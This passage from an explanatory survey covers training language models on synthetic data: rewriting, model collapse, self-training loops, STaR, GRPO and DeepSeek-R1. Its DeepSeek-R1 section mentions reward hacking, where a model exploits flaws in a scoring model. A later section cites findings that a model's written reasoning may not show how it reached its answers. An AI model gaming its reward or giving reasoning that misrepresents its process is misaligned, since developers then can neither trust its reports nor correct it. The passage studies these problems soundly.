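Rewritten text can also be too uniform. Niklaus and colleagues asked several models of similar size to turn pages into mathematical word problems. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, Alibaba's Qwen 3 always produced both a problem and a solution, while Hugging Face's SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68% of the time. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's data performed better. In a sample of 10,000, 7,619 of Qwen's outputs opened with the same word, whereas SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. The team calls this template collapse and thinks it outweighed the benefit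 of Qwen's more complete outputs. Some neatly formatted solutions also contained arithmetic errors.

A different kind of repetition occurs when a developer has few pages and rewrites each one many times. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 300 million weights on only 200 million tokens of real text, with as much computing as it could use. Its loss on new web text was 3.55. Adding 32 rewrites of every page lowered the loss to 3.41, meaning the model gave the actual next token about 15% more probability on average. They estimate that a model without rewrites would need 1.48 times as much real text to do as well. The gains levelled off at around 32 rewrites per page.

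Rearranging the same rewrites helped further. Developers normally shuffle rewrites as if they were unrelated documents. Kim and colleagues instead joined all the rewrites of a page end to end, with the original last, to form a "megadocument", which raised the figure from 1.48 to 1.64. A second method split the page into pieces and inserted model-written explanations of how each part leads to the next, which raised it to 1.80. The longer documents let the model train for about five times as many steps before it began to overfit, meaning that it memorised its training text and did worse on new text.

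### When a model rewrites for itself

In most of these experiments, the rewriter was stronger than the student model. In the megadocument study, the rewriter was Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 27 times as many weights as the student and had trained on roughly 78,000 times as much text. Some of the student's improvement could therefore be distillation, because the rewrites may contain information from Llama's training that wasn't in the original text.

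Kim and colleagues argue that distillation doesn't fully explain the benefit of rewriting. When they made the student five times larger, rewriting helped it more, even though the gap between student and rewriter had narrowed. But the larger student still had only about a fifth as many weights as Llama.

Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025) tested self-training more directly in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite documents, then continued pretraining the same model on the rewrites, without using a stronger model. One set of documents came from QuALITY, a test with questions about long texts. Training on the original documents improved Llama's score on the test by at most 3.5%, while training on the same number of tokens of its own rewrites improved it by 16.6%.

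The information still came from documents that people wrote, which Llama restated in forms it could learn from. Letting a model look up relevant passages while it answers gives one estimate of how much there was to gain. An earlier study found that lookup added 21.86% on QuALITY, so the gain from the rewrites was roughly three-quarters of that.

Rewriting helped much less in anatomy. Kotha and colleagues had Llama rewrite the textbook *Gray's Anatomy* and tested it on a standard set of multiple-choice questions. Training on the original text improved its score by at most 1.5%, and training on the rewrites improved it by at most 3.0%. Letting the model look up passages in the book improved its score by 12.6%, so the book contained useful information that the model didn't learn from the rewrites.

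Kotha and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of how closely the questions follow the text, though they leave the explanation open. People wrote the QuALITY questions about those documents, whereas the anatomy questions probably came from other sources. If they are right, the QuALITY result overstates what a developer would gain from having a model rewrite its documents when the later questions aren't based on them.

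### Why a better rewriter hardly helps

A model that improves by training on its own rewrites could in principle produce better rewrites for the next round of training. For the gains to compound, better models must produce better rewrites. Four teams tested whether they do by varying the size of the rewriting model while keeping the model trained on the rewrites the same.

| Study | Student | Generators | Result |
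|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI | 1 billion weights | Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion | Average accuracy of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% |
| Kang and colleagues | 1 billion | Llama with 3, 8 and 70 billion | 8 billion beat 3 billion; 70 billion was no better than 8 billion, and worse for encyclopedia-style rewrites |
| Kotha and colleagues | 8 billion | Llama with 3, 8 and 70 billion | A gain of 3.8% from 3 to 8 billion, and 1.2% from 8 to 70 billion |
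| Niklaus and colleagues | 6.2 billion | Gemma with 0.27, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | Average score of 14.39, 16.85, 16.69, 17.06 and 16.69 |

The model that rewrites the text has to reach a minimum standard, but making it larger than somewhere between 1 and 8 billion weights added little benefit. A model's general ability was also a poor predictor of how good its training data would be. When DatologyAI compared four models from different developers, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark scores but produced the best training data.

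Gains from ordinary rephrasing are unlikely to compound over repeated rounds. Replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B as the generator added only 1.2%, even though the difference in capability between the two models is far larger than any improvement a round of rewriting has achieved. If an 8-billion-weight model becomes slightly better by training on its own rewrites, its next set of rewrites should therefore be about as useful as the first.

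Kotha and colleagues also tried something closer to a second round. They first trained the generator on the documents, to teach it more about the subject, and then used it to rewrite them. The student model improved no more than it did with the original generator's rewrites.

A developer with a fixed set of documents can still use more computing power to produce more rewrites of the same quality, but the returns diminish. On QuALITY, the gains continued through hundreds of rewrites per document, with each doubling of the number of rewrites adding about the same amount. Ten such gains would therefore take roughly 1,000 times as many rewrites.

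The plateau probably occurs because rephrasing is easy. The page supplies the content, so once a model can restate it accurately, more knowledge or reasoning ability helps little. There are signs that this ability may matter more for harder kinds of generation. When Niklaus and colleagues prompted generators to reason about a page and plan before rewriting it, one with 4 billion weights scored 14.58, compared with 13.72 for one with a billion.

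DatologyAI cautions that the plateau may depend on its setup and could shift with more advanced methods or harder benchmarks. Kotha and colleagues leave open whether another way of generating data would allow repeated improvement. The students in these experiments were also far smaller than leading models, and swapping generators only indirectly tests what several full rounds would do.

### Training a model to write its own study notes

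A developer could train a generator specifically to write text that other models, or later versions of itself, learn from. This may work better than improving the generator's general ability. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Self-Adapting Language Models* with SEAL, a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads a short passage and writes notes listing things the passage implies. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the notes, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. The copy's accuracy is the score for the notes. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five sets of notes, and the software keeps the highest-scoring set. It then fine-tunes the original model to write notes like the ones it kept. The main experiment repeated this twice.

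This is reinforcement learning in which the score measures how much the model learns from the notes. Zweiger and colleagues tested the trained model on SQuAD passages not used in training, both one at a time and 200 together.

| What the model trained on | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
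| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing it could use to answer questions, which fits what Allen-Zhu and Li found with biographies. SEAL made the model's notes considerably more useful. They matched or beat notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, although the lead with one passage was only 0.7 points.

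Changing the prompt had as large an effect as the training. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing its implications, accuracy with one passage was 49.4%, higher than SEAL achieved with its standard prompt. Two rounds of SEAL training with the rewriting prompt raised accuracy to 55.6%. The comparison with GPT-4.1 used only the standard prompt, so it might also have done better if asked for rewrites.

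SEAL shows that improving a generator can help if the goal is to make its writing more useful. But most of the benefit came early. With the rewriting prompt, the first round raised accuracy by 5.9 points and the second by 0.3. With a prompt for a long list of implications, the second round lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 51.8%. Further rounds also brought diminishing returns with the standard prompt. The model seems to settle quickly on a style of short, separate facts, which leaves it little more to learn about writing notes.

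In SEAL, people wrote the passages, as well as the questions and reference answers used to score the model's notes, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the model's answers matched. The Decoder's *Researchers say they may have found a ladder* overlooked this when it described SEAL as letting models improve themselves "without outside help". A developer with a pile of new documents would have no questions written for them. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself, but what it would choose to ask is a separate problem.

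Scoring is also slow because each set of notes requires its own fine-tuning run. One evaluation takes 30 to 45 seconds, and a round with 50 passages took about six hours on two high-end processors.

A second experiment let a much smaller model choose how to train itself on visual puzzles. It picked from a list of training settings and ways to vary the examples, such as rotating them. After SEAL training, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test covered only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

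The most serious obstacle to repeated use is forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages, updated its weights after each one, and retested it on all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on earlier passages declined as the updates accumulated, though it didn't collapse. SEAL's score doesn't reward the model for keeping what it already knows, so notes that teach a new passage well can score well even if training on them damages older knowledge. To limit forgetting, *STABLE* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, adds a gate that measures how much each proposed update disturbs the model, then accepts the update, scales it down or rejects it.

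## What happens when a model is trained again and again on its own unchecked text?

Training each new model on unchecked text that the previous model wrote without a source text can lead, after several generations, to model collapse, in which the models lose variety, then accuracy, and may end up producing nonsense. The severity depends largely on whether the developer keeps the original human text.

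### How variety disappears

Any finite sample leaves out some rare cases. In Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs*, Leqi Liu, an AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the example of a model that describes furry cats well but has lost what it knew about hairless ones. Suppose one cat description in 100 is about a hairless cat. A sample of 300 descriptions then has about a 5% chance of including none. A model that learns only from a sample with none will describe only furry cats, and so will any later model trained only on its descriptions. Other samples will include too many hairless cats, so their share can rise or fall from one generation to the next, but once it reaches zero, it stays there.

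The normal distribution, or bell curve, is the easiest case to calculate. It has a mean and a variance, which measures variety as the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose we take 100 samples from a true distribution and fit a curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. (Pretraining chooses a model's weights on the same principle.) We then draw 100 new samples from the fitted curve, fit another curve to those, and repeat.

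Each fit is slightly too narrow on average, because its variance is measured from the samples' own mean, which lies closer to them than the true mean does. With *n* samples, the expected variance of the fit is (*n* − 1)/*n* times the variance of the distribution they came from. For 100 samples that is 99%, so the expected variance falls by 1% a round. After 100 rounds it is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰).

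Most runs lose more than that, because a few in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up. The median run has only about 13% of its variance left. The mean also wanders, since each sample's mean is slightly off and nothing pulls the next fit back. After 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 standard deviations from its starting point. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.)

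Larger samples slow this down. With a million samples, the expected variance falls by only a millionth per round. In a training run on billions of tokens, sampling error alone would therefore hardly affect common features of text, though it would still remove sufficiently rare ones.

Other errors don't shrink as the sample grows. No model represents its training data exactly, and the software that generates text often picks likely tokens at a higher rate than the model's probabilities specify. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *ForTIFAI* that this way of picking tokens would make common phrases too common even if the model were perfect.

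### The experiment that made collapse famous

The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with only 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They then had the model continue passages of text and trained the next generation on its output.

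By the ninth generation, the model was writing nonsense. According to Science News, it responded to a prompt about 14th-century architecture with a list of types of jackrabbit. Shumailov and colleagues also found that rare cases disappeared in two simpler kinds of generative model, so the problem isn't specific to language models.

In the runs that ended in nonsense, generated text had replaced all the real text. In another set of runs, the team kept some of the original data, and the models deteriorated only slightly. Shumailov told Science News that large AI companies check their data closely enough to catch such problems early, so their users are unlikely to notice any effect. He was more concerned about individuals building models on a smaller scale.

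### Keeping the old data

Developers have little reason to delete their human-written text when they add synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping it by training each generation of models on the original data plus everything earlier generations had produced. According to *When AI summaries become your sources* (2026), loss on new text stayed level or fell in the language-model experiments, although image models still got somewhat worse.

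The normal distribution shows why the error stays bounded when new data is added to the old. The mean of each new batch of 100 samples differs from the current mean by a random amount. If the batch replaces the old data, the next fitted mean shifts by that full amount. If the batch is added to the old data, batch number *t* makes up only 1/*t* of the total, so it shifts the mean by 1/*t* of that amount and adds only 1/*t*² as much squared error.

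The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the expected squared error in the mean stays below about 1.64 times that of the first fit, however many rounds there are. The share of variance lost each round also shrinks, from 1% in the first round to 1%/*t*² in round *t*. After 100 rounds, the curve's expected variance is still 98% of its original value, although only 1% of the samples are real.

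Even a little real data can prevent complete collapse. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo (2025) studied exponential families, a group of statistical models that includes the normal distribution. Repeatedly fitting these models to their own samples by maximum likelihood always ends in collapse, but adding one outside data point can prevent it. This works even when the generated points vastly outnumber the real one, according to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026). The team found something similar in a simple type of neural network but has not yet tested large language models.

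However, a model can avoid collapse and still be quite inaccurate. The table compares three ways of running the normal-distribution example for 100 rounds. It gives errors in the mean in units of the original standard deviation.

| What each round trains on | Expected variance left | Typical error in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples from the latest fit | 37% | 0.80 |
| The same, plus one fresh real sample | 68% | 0.56 |
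| All earlier samples, plus 100 from the latest fit | 98% | 0.13 |

With one fresh real sample per round, the expected variance settles at about two-thirds of the true value. Keeping the data from every round works much better, but it takes more compute, because the hundredth round trains on 100 times as much data as the first.

Accumulating data isn't guaranteed to prevent collapse in every kind of model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that under standard statistical assumptions, models trained on accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. But they also constructed cases that violate some of those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly even though the original data stay in the training set. Nobody has shown which result applies to large language models, so researchers have to find out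 by experiment.

### Three rounds with OLMo-2

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, ran the naive method on two models far more capable than OPT-125m: the versions of OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. OLMo-2's developers have published its pretraining data, so the team could measure how well each generation still predicted that text.

In each round, the current model wrote a billion tokens, and the team continued pretraining it on them. The model started each text with no prompt, or with 3 or 64 tokens from the original pretraining data. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks and the perplexity on the original data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log *p*, so a perplexity of 11 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 11 equally likely tokens.

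| Measure | Before | After 3 rounds, no prompt | 3-token prompts | 64-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, 7 billion weights | 59.9 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| Average score, 13 billion weights | 65.3 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| Perplexity, 7 billion weights | 11.0 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Perplexity, 13 billion weights | 9.6 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

The average score never rose above its starting value, even with filtering. In a one-round test on the smaller model, the team generated three billion tokens, ranked the texts by how predictable they were to the model, and trained it on only the most predictable, middle or least predictable third. The scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, so the best filter only returned the model to its starting score.

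To check whether the training settings were at fault, Nakamura and colleagues also trained both models on a billion tokens from the corpus that OLMo-2's developers had used for the next stage of pretraining. The smaller model's score rose to 60.6. The larger model's stayed at 65.3, compared with 64.5 after one round on its own text. This supports their view that the generated text did the damage, though training on the corpus did not improve the larger model's score.

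The generated text got worse faster than the scores did. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared samples of it with samples of the original pretraining data. When the smaller model generated text without a prompt, GPT-4o chose that text over the original 10.8% of the time in the first round and 1.4% in the third.

Nakamura and colleagues suspected that a loss of diversity was the cause, but the average similarity between texts had no consistent relationship with the scores, so they conclude that it is unlikely to be the main cause. But rare cases could easily disappear without changing the average much. If all the hairless cats disappeared from a million cat descriptions, the descriptions would be only slightly more alike on average.

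A fall of 0.9 to 2.2 points over three rounds is much milder than OPT-125m's decline into nonsense by its ninth generation. The studies differ in model size, amount of text and number of rounds, so we can't tell which of these explains the difference. Nakamura and colleagues also argue that the self-improvement other researchers report comes from human-designed pipelines that bring in intelligence from outside. They infer this, since they did not run such a pipeline themselves.

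### When a model's own text helps

An equally simple method produced gains in a different experiment. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted models with only the marker that opens a document and let them write. They then fine-tuned each model for 40 passes over five million tokens of the resulting text.

Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, improved steadily on science questions and the common-sense test HellaSwag, and modestly at programming. The most varied text produced a sharp early gain on school mathematics that faded as training continued. The same amount of ordinary text from a public collection didn't help with mathematics and made the model worse at programming.

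But when the team repeated the procedure with Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the model gained nothing in mathematics and got substantially worse at programming. It improved only on multiple-choice tests of comprehension and knowledge, where ordinary text often helped as much or more.

Unexpectedly, the small Qwen model learned most from its own text. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation, came next, followed by text from the more capable but differently trained Qwen3-8B. Text from Llama helped least and often did harm. Qwen's text helped Llama no more than Llama's own text did, so better quality alone doesn't explain the difference.

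Alemohammad and colleagues think the training brings out abilities that a model already has but rarely uses, and that this works only if the text suits the model. They ruled out some simpler explanations, such as how predictable the text is. One set of the small Qwen model's own text and one set of Llama's were almost equally hard for the Qwen model to predict, but only its own text helped. The researchers didn't directly measure how well the text suited the model, so its role remains a hypothesis.

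This result is compatible with the one for OLMo-2. Alemohammad and colleagues generated text only once, from the original model. They also used a learning rate of one millionth, compared with 60 millionths for the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, so each training step changed the weights much less.

The choice of model may matter too. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that even random rewards greatly improved a mathematical version of Qwen2.5, but not Llama or OLMo models. Qwen may have more unused ability for weak training signals to bring out.

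The same procedure made another family of models forget text they had memorised. Alemohammad and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B the first 50 tokens of 40,000 passages from its pretraining data and counted how many it completed word for word. For ordinary text, the count fell from about 540 to 34. Over the same training, the model's score rose by about 2.5 points on science questions and 1.5 on HellaSwag.

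They present this as a possible benefit, since memorised passages can include private information. This also resembles the first stage of collapse, in which a model loses specific and unusual details while its average performance stays about the same. The benchmarks they used wouldn't detect the loss of many rare facts.

### Slowing the decline

A developer who can't tell human text from generated text could change how the model learns from both. In a 2026 study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues noticed that a fine-tuned model assigns higher probabilities to tokens in its own text than to tokens in unfamiliar text. Their method, truncated cross-entropy, skips any token whose probability under the model is already above a set threshold, such as 0.9, so training concentrates on less predictable tokens.

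For example, if each round drew 100 samples from a normal distribution and discarded the one closest to the middle, the remaining 99 would have nearly the same total squared distance from the middle, spread over one fewer sample. That would roughly cancel the expected 1% loss of variance. Discarding too many samples would make the variance grow without limit, which could happen in the team's own simulation when the threshold was 0.80 instead of 0.85. Even when the method preserves the variance, it gives the model no information about the true mean.

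The tests used models with about a billion weights and a harsher form of accumulation than Gerstgrasser's. At each stage, the latest model rewrote the entire previous training set, and the researchers added one new portion of real text. The share of real text fell from 100% to about 15% by the sixth stage, when the oldest portions had been rewritten several times.

Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports that the method let models tolerate more than 2.3 times as high a proportion of synthetic data. The preprint's abstract makes a similar claim, but the figure comes from counting rounds of regeneration. The team tested how well a model recalled facts from the first portion of text and defined failure as a score below 75%, where guessing gives 50%. The model failed between the first and second rounds with ordinary training, and after three rounds with the new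 method. The preprint's conclusion, however, gives the improvement as 1.7 times.

The benefit looks smaller on benchmark scores. On Wikipedia text, Llama's average fell from 65.9% to 59.4% with ordinary training and from 67.8% to 61.1% with truncated cross-entropy. Truncated cross-entropy was already about two points ahead before any synthetic data was added, and both versions then lost about six and a half points. On a mixed dataset that included mathematics, it reduced Llama's decline slightly, from 5.8 points to 5.1. It seems to be a somewhat better way to fine-tune these models, but the evidence that it protects them from collapse is weaker.

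Theoretical results conflict on whether a model's confidence can identify good data. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that errors grow exponentially without enough real data, but that a model can prevent this by filtering its outputs by its own confidence. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites later work by Qiao and colleagues in which selection speeds up collapse when the selected data are biased. The predictability filter that failed to improve OLMo-2 also relied on the model's confidence.

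### Zenil's argument that collapse is inevitable

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, argues that any system that relies more and more on its own output must degenerate. Call the distribution of real data *P* and the model's distribution after *t* rounds *Q*ₜ. If a share αₜ of the training data is fresh real data and the latest model wrote the rest, the next model learns from the mixture

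αₜ*P* + (1 − αₜ)*Q*ₜ.

Zenil first considers a completely closed loop, in which αₜ is zero. A sample of *N* outputs will usually miss anything much rarer than one in *N*, and a model that fits the sample closely will lose whatever the sample missed. Repeating this reduces the model's entropy, a measure of variety, until few distinct outputs remain. The shrinking bell curve is an example.

The other main result concerns a loop in which αₜ gradually falls to zero. If μₜ is the model's mean, μ_P is the true mean and ξₜ is the random error in one round of training, then

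μₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)μₜ + αₜμ_P + ξₜ.

The term αₜμ_P pulls the model back towards the truth. As αₜ approaches zero, this pull disappears and the errors add up as a random walk. Zenil considers this the relevant case because a system that always needs fresh outside data isn't improving on its own.

Zenil's own equations show that a developer who keeps adding real data avoids this outcome. If real data make up a constant 10% of the mixture and the model fits it perfectly, the influence of the starting model shrinks by a tenth each round and falls below 1% after 44 rounds. With random errors, the squared error in the mean levels off at about 5.3 times its value after a single round, instead of growing indefinitely.

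The argument also assumes that developers discard old data. In Zenil's mixture, all the synthetic data come from the latest model. If a developer instead keeps the old data and adds no fresh real data after the first round, αₜ is zero from then on, yet the bell curve keeps 98% of its expected variance. A lack of fresh data therefore doesn't make collapse inevitable if the original data remain in use. But accumulation adds no new knowledge of the world, so the model could still stagnate.

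A checker also changes the loop by selecting which outputs the next model learns from. Zenil exempts systems whose ground truth is "strictly encoded in a formal, executable environment". This covers systems that use a proof checker or the rules of chess, so Zenil's argument doesn't apply to much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

Zenil argues that no perfect checker exists for open-ended subjects. A checker that is a model trained on the system's outputs can degenerate too, and if the checker is a crude fixed rule, a model can learn to exploit it. These problems are serious, but the theorems don't prove that an imperfect checker must lead to collapse. A checker that is usually right still adds information that a closed loop lacks.

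Zenil also claims that "no growth in 'intelligence' is possible" in a closed loop, partly because of the data processing inequality. The inequality limits how much information a model has, but Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with biographies showed that a model can't always use what it has memorised. Similarly, finding a mathematical proof is an achievement even if the proof follows entirely from axioms the model has already learned. A closed loop could therefore improve a model's abilities for a while without adding information, as the small Qwen model's gains suggest.

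### Does any model-written data ruin a model?

Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* concludes from Zenil's paper that models need constant training on human-written data to prevent collapse. A commenter on the article points out that a model's weights don't change unless someone trains it. If a round of training makes the model worse, the developer can go back to the previous version. Collapse could therefore stop a developer from improving a model this way, but the developer would still have the version that works.

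Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues attribute a stronger-sounding claim to Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that a larger training set eventually stops improving the model, because the errors in the synthetic part don't average out. That would matter to a developer who hopes to benefit from ever more data. It doesn't mean that a model trained on 99% human text will produce nonsense or be worse than a model trained on less data.

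Whether synthetic data help also depends on what they were made from. Adding rewrites of real documents usually helped, but the OLMo-2 models got worse when trained on text they had generated with at most 64 tokens of a real document to work from. A developer who knows only that a model wrote some of the training data can't predict whether the data will help.

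## How does a model learn from its own answers when something outside it checks them?

A checker lets a model train on its own answers without training on most of its mistakes. The model attempts each problem several times, the developer trains it on the attempts that pass, and the improved model tries again. This works only if the model solves a problem at least occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

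### Two early versions of the loop

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and thousands of questions that came with answers but no reasoning. They showed the model about ten worked examples, then had it write out its reasoning and an answer for each question. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer and fine-tuned the original model on it. The fine-tuned model then attempted the questions again, and the cycle continued until scores stopped rising.

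On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% with the worked examples alone and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers without any reasoning. STaR raised its score to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. The team reported its best result and measured it on development questions instead of the withheld test set, so the figure may be slightly too high.

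A question the model always gets wrong contributes nothing to this kind of training, so Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and then deleted the hint from the training example. Without hints, the CommonsenseQA score was 68.8%. Hints barely helped with school mathematics problems. The final model for those problems had learned from only 28.7% of the training questions and scored 10.7% on the test, compared with 5.8% for a model fine-tuned on answers alone.

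A model can learn to solve problems in later rounds that were too hard for it in the first. When GPT-J learned to add long numbers without hints, it generally did badly at sums of a given length until it could do sums one digit shorter. But a model needs some initial ability to improve this way, and GPT-2, an older and weaker model, did not improve even in arithmetic.

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) applied a similar method, ReST-EM, to larger models from Google's PaLM 2 family. Each model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 coding problems. The team kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data.

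Training on these solutions worked better than training on solutions people had written. This held when both sets contained one solution to each of about 5,000 questions, so quantity alone doesn't explain the difference. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own, which fits the finding that a small Qwen model learned most from its own unchecked text.

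Repeating the loop brought diminishing returns. In mathematics, the larger model scored 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repetition helped slightly more than extra data. In programming, the second round made the model worse on new problems, though it kept improving on the training problems. Singh and colleagues suspect it overfitted to a small set of problems.

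### Why the model must sometimes succeed

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance that it fails eight times in a row is 0.8⁸, or 17%, so it finds at least one correct answer 83% of the time. If its chance is only 0.1% per attempt, the probability of at least one correct answer in eight attempts is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%. A developer with 1,000 such problems would run 8,000 attempts and get about eight correct answers to train on.

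The general form of the loop is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward *r* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. STaR and ReST-EM raise the average reward by training the model on the attempts that passed. Newer methods usually also make failed attempts less likely, and they update the model after every batch of problems rather than after it has attempted them all.

One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem. It gives each attempt a score called its advantage:

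*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two attempts out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, so a rare success has more influence.

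If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. A problem is therefore useful only while the model gets it right some of the time, and a developer needs new, harder problems as the model improves.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this training on a large model. In the first experiment, the team trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, skipping the usual fine-tuning on human examples. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Fixed rules compared its final mathematics answers with the known ones, and test cases checked its programs. The team also rewarded the model for separating its reasoning from its final answer.

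Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking its most common answer from 16 attempts raised this to 86.7%. Its responses also grew much longer because it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. Nobody had given it examples of this behaviour during reinforcement learning, but longer and more careful responses earned more reward.

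However, the model's pretraining data may already have included such examples. The data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek found that some of the web pages included many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned indirectly from stronger models before it began learning from its own attempts.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the finished DeepSeek-R1, the team added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, fine-tuned the model on selected outputs, and ran more reinforcement learning. For general requests, which have no answer key, a separate model scored how helpful the responses were. The team used that score in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on it for longer could teach DeepSeek-R1 to exploit flaws in the scoring model, a problem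 known as reward hacking.

### Where the improvement comes from

The data processing inequality suggests an objection to all of this: a model shouldn't be able to learn anything by processing its own output.

Part of the answer is that the checker adds information. How much it adds depends on how uncertain the verdict was. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in a pass-or-fail verdict is

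−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A verdict gives an average of 1 bit of information when *p*, the model's chance of solving the problem, is 50%, 0.72 bits when it is 20%, and 0.01 bits when it is 0.1%. Verdicts on problems the model almost never solves give almost no information because they are so predictable.

Even useful pass-or-fail verdicts give a model little information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million in total. At one bit each, the verdicts on those attempts come to less than 0.7 megabytes, compared with 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data. The checker therefore mostly helped to select the better answers among those the model could already produce, and can't have taught it much mathematics from scratch.

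The objection concerns information, but much of what a model lacks is computation. The prime factors of 1,022,117 follow from the number itself, so working them out adds no information. But finding them takes many trial divisions, while confirming that 1,009 × 1,013 is correct takes one multiplication. Similarly, a model may need hundreds of attempts to find a solution that a checker can confirm at once. Training on that solution stores the result of the search in the weights, and a later version may solve similar problems on the first attempt.

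Reinforcement learning with a checker is a good way to improve at mathematics, but a poor way to learn facts that nobody could work out, such as a stranger's birthday. A model could guess dates and have a checker mark them, but it would need about 183 guesses on average, even if it never repeated one. Reading a sentence that gives the date would be far quicker.

Whether a model can improve this way also depends on having a reliable checker. DeepSeek considers it an open problem to train models on tasks such as writing, because no fixed rule can decide whether an essay is good. For such tasks, it also used data from human annotators.

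Even a correct answer key checks only the answer, not the reasoning. On a five-choice test, a model that guesses is right 20% of the time, and training on those correct guesses reinforces whatever reasoning came before them. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied attempts produced more correct answers with faulty reasoning, and that training on them made the model worse. Singh and colleagues avoided STaR's hints because, in preliminary experiments, hints substantially increased the number of solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning.

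*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer and whether the reasoning supports that answer. The first test cuts the reasoning short at different points to see whether the answer changes. The second gives the reasoning alone to another model to see whether it can work out the answer. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to ensure either property. This training can still improve a model's answers, but developers can't assume that the written reasoning shows how the model reached them.

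### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof avoids the problem of faulty reasoning by writing its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software checks every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe how they built it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025).

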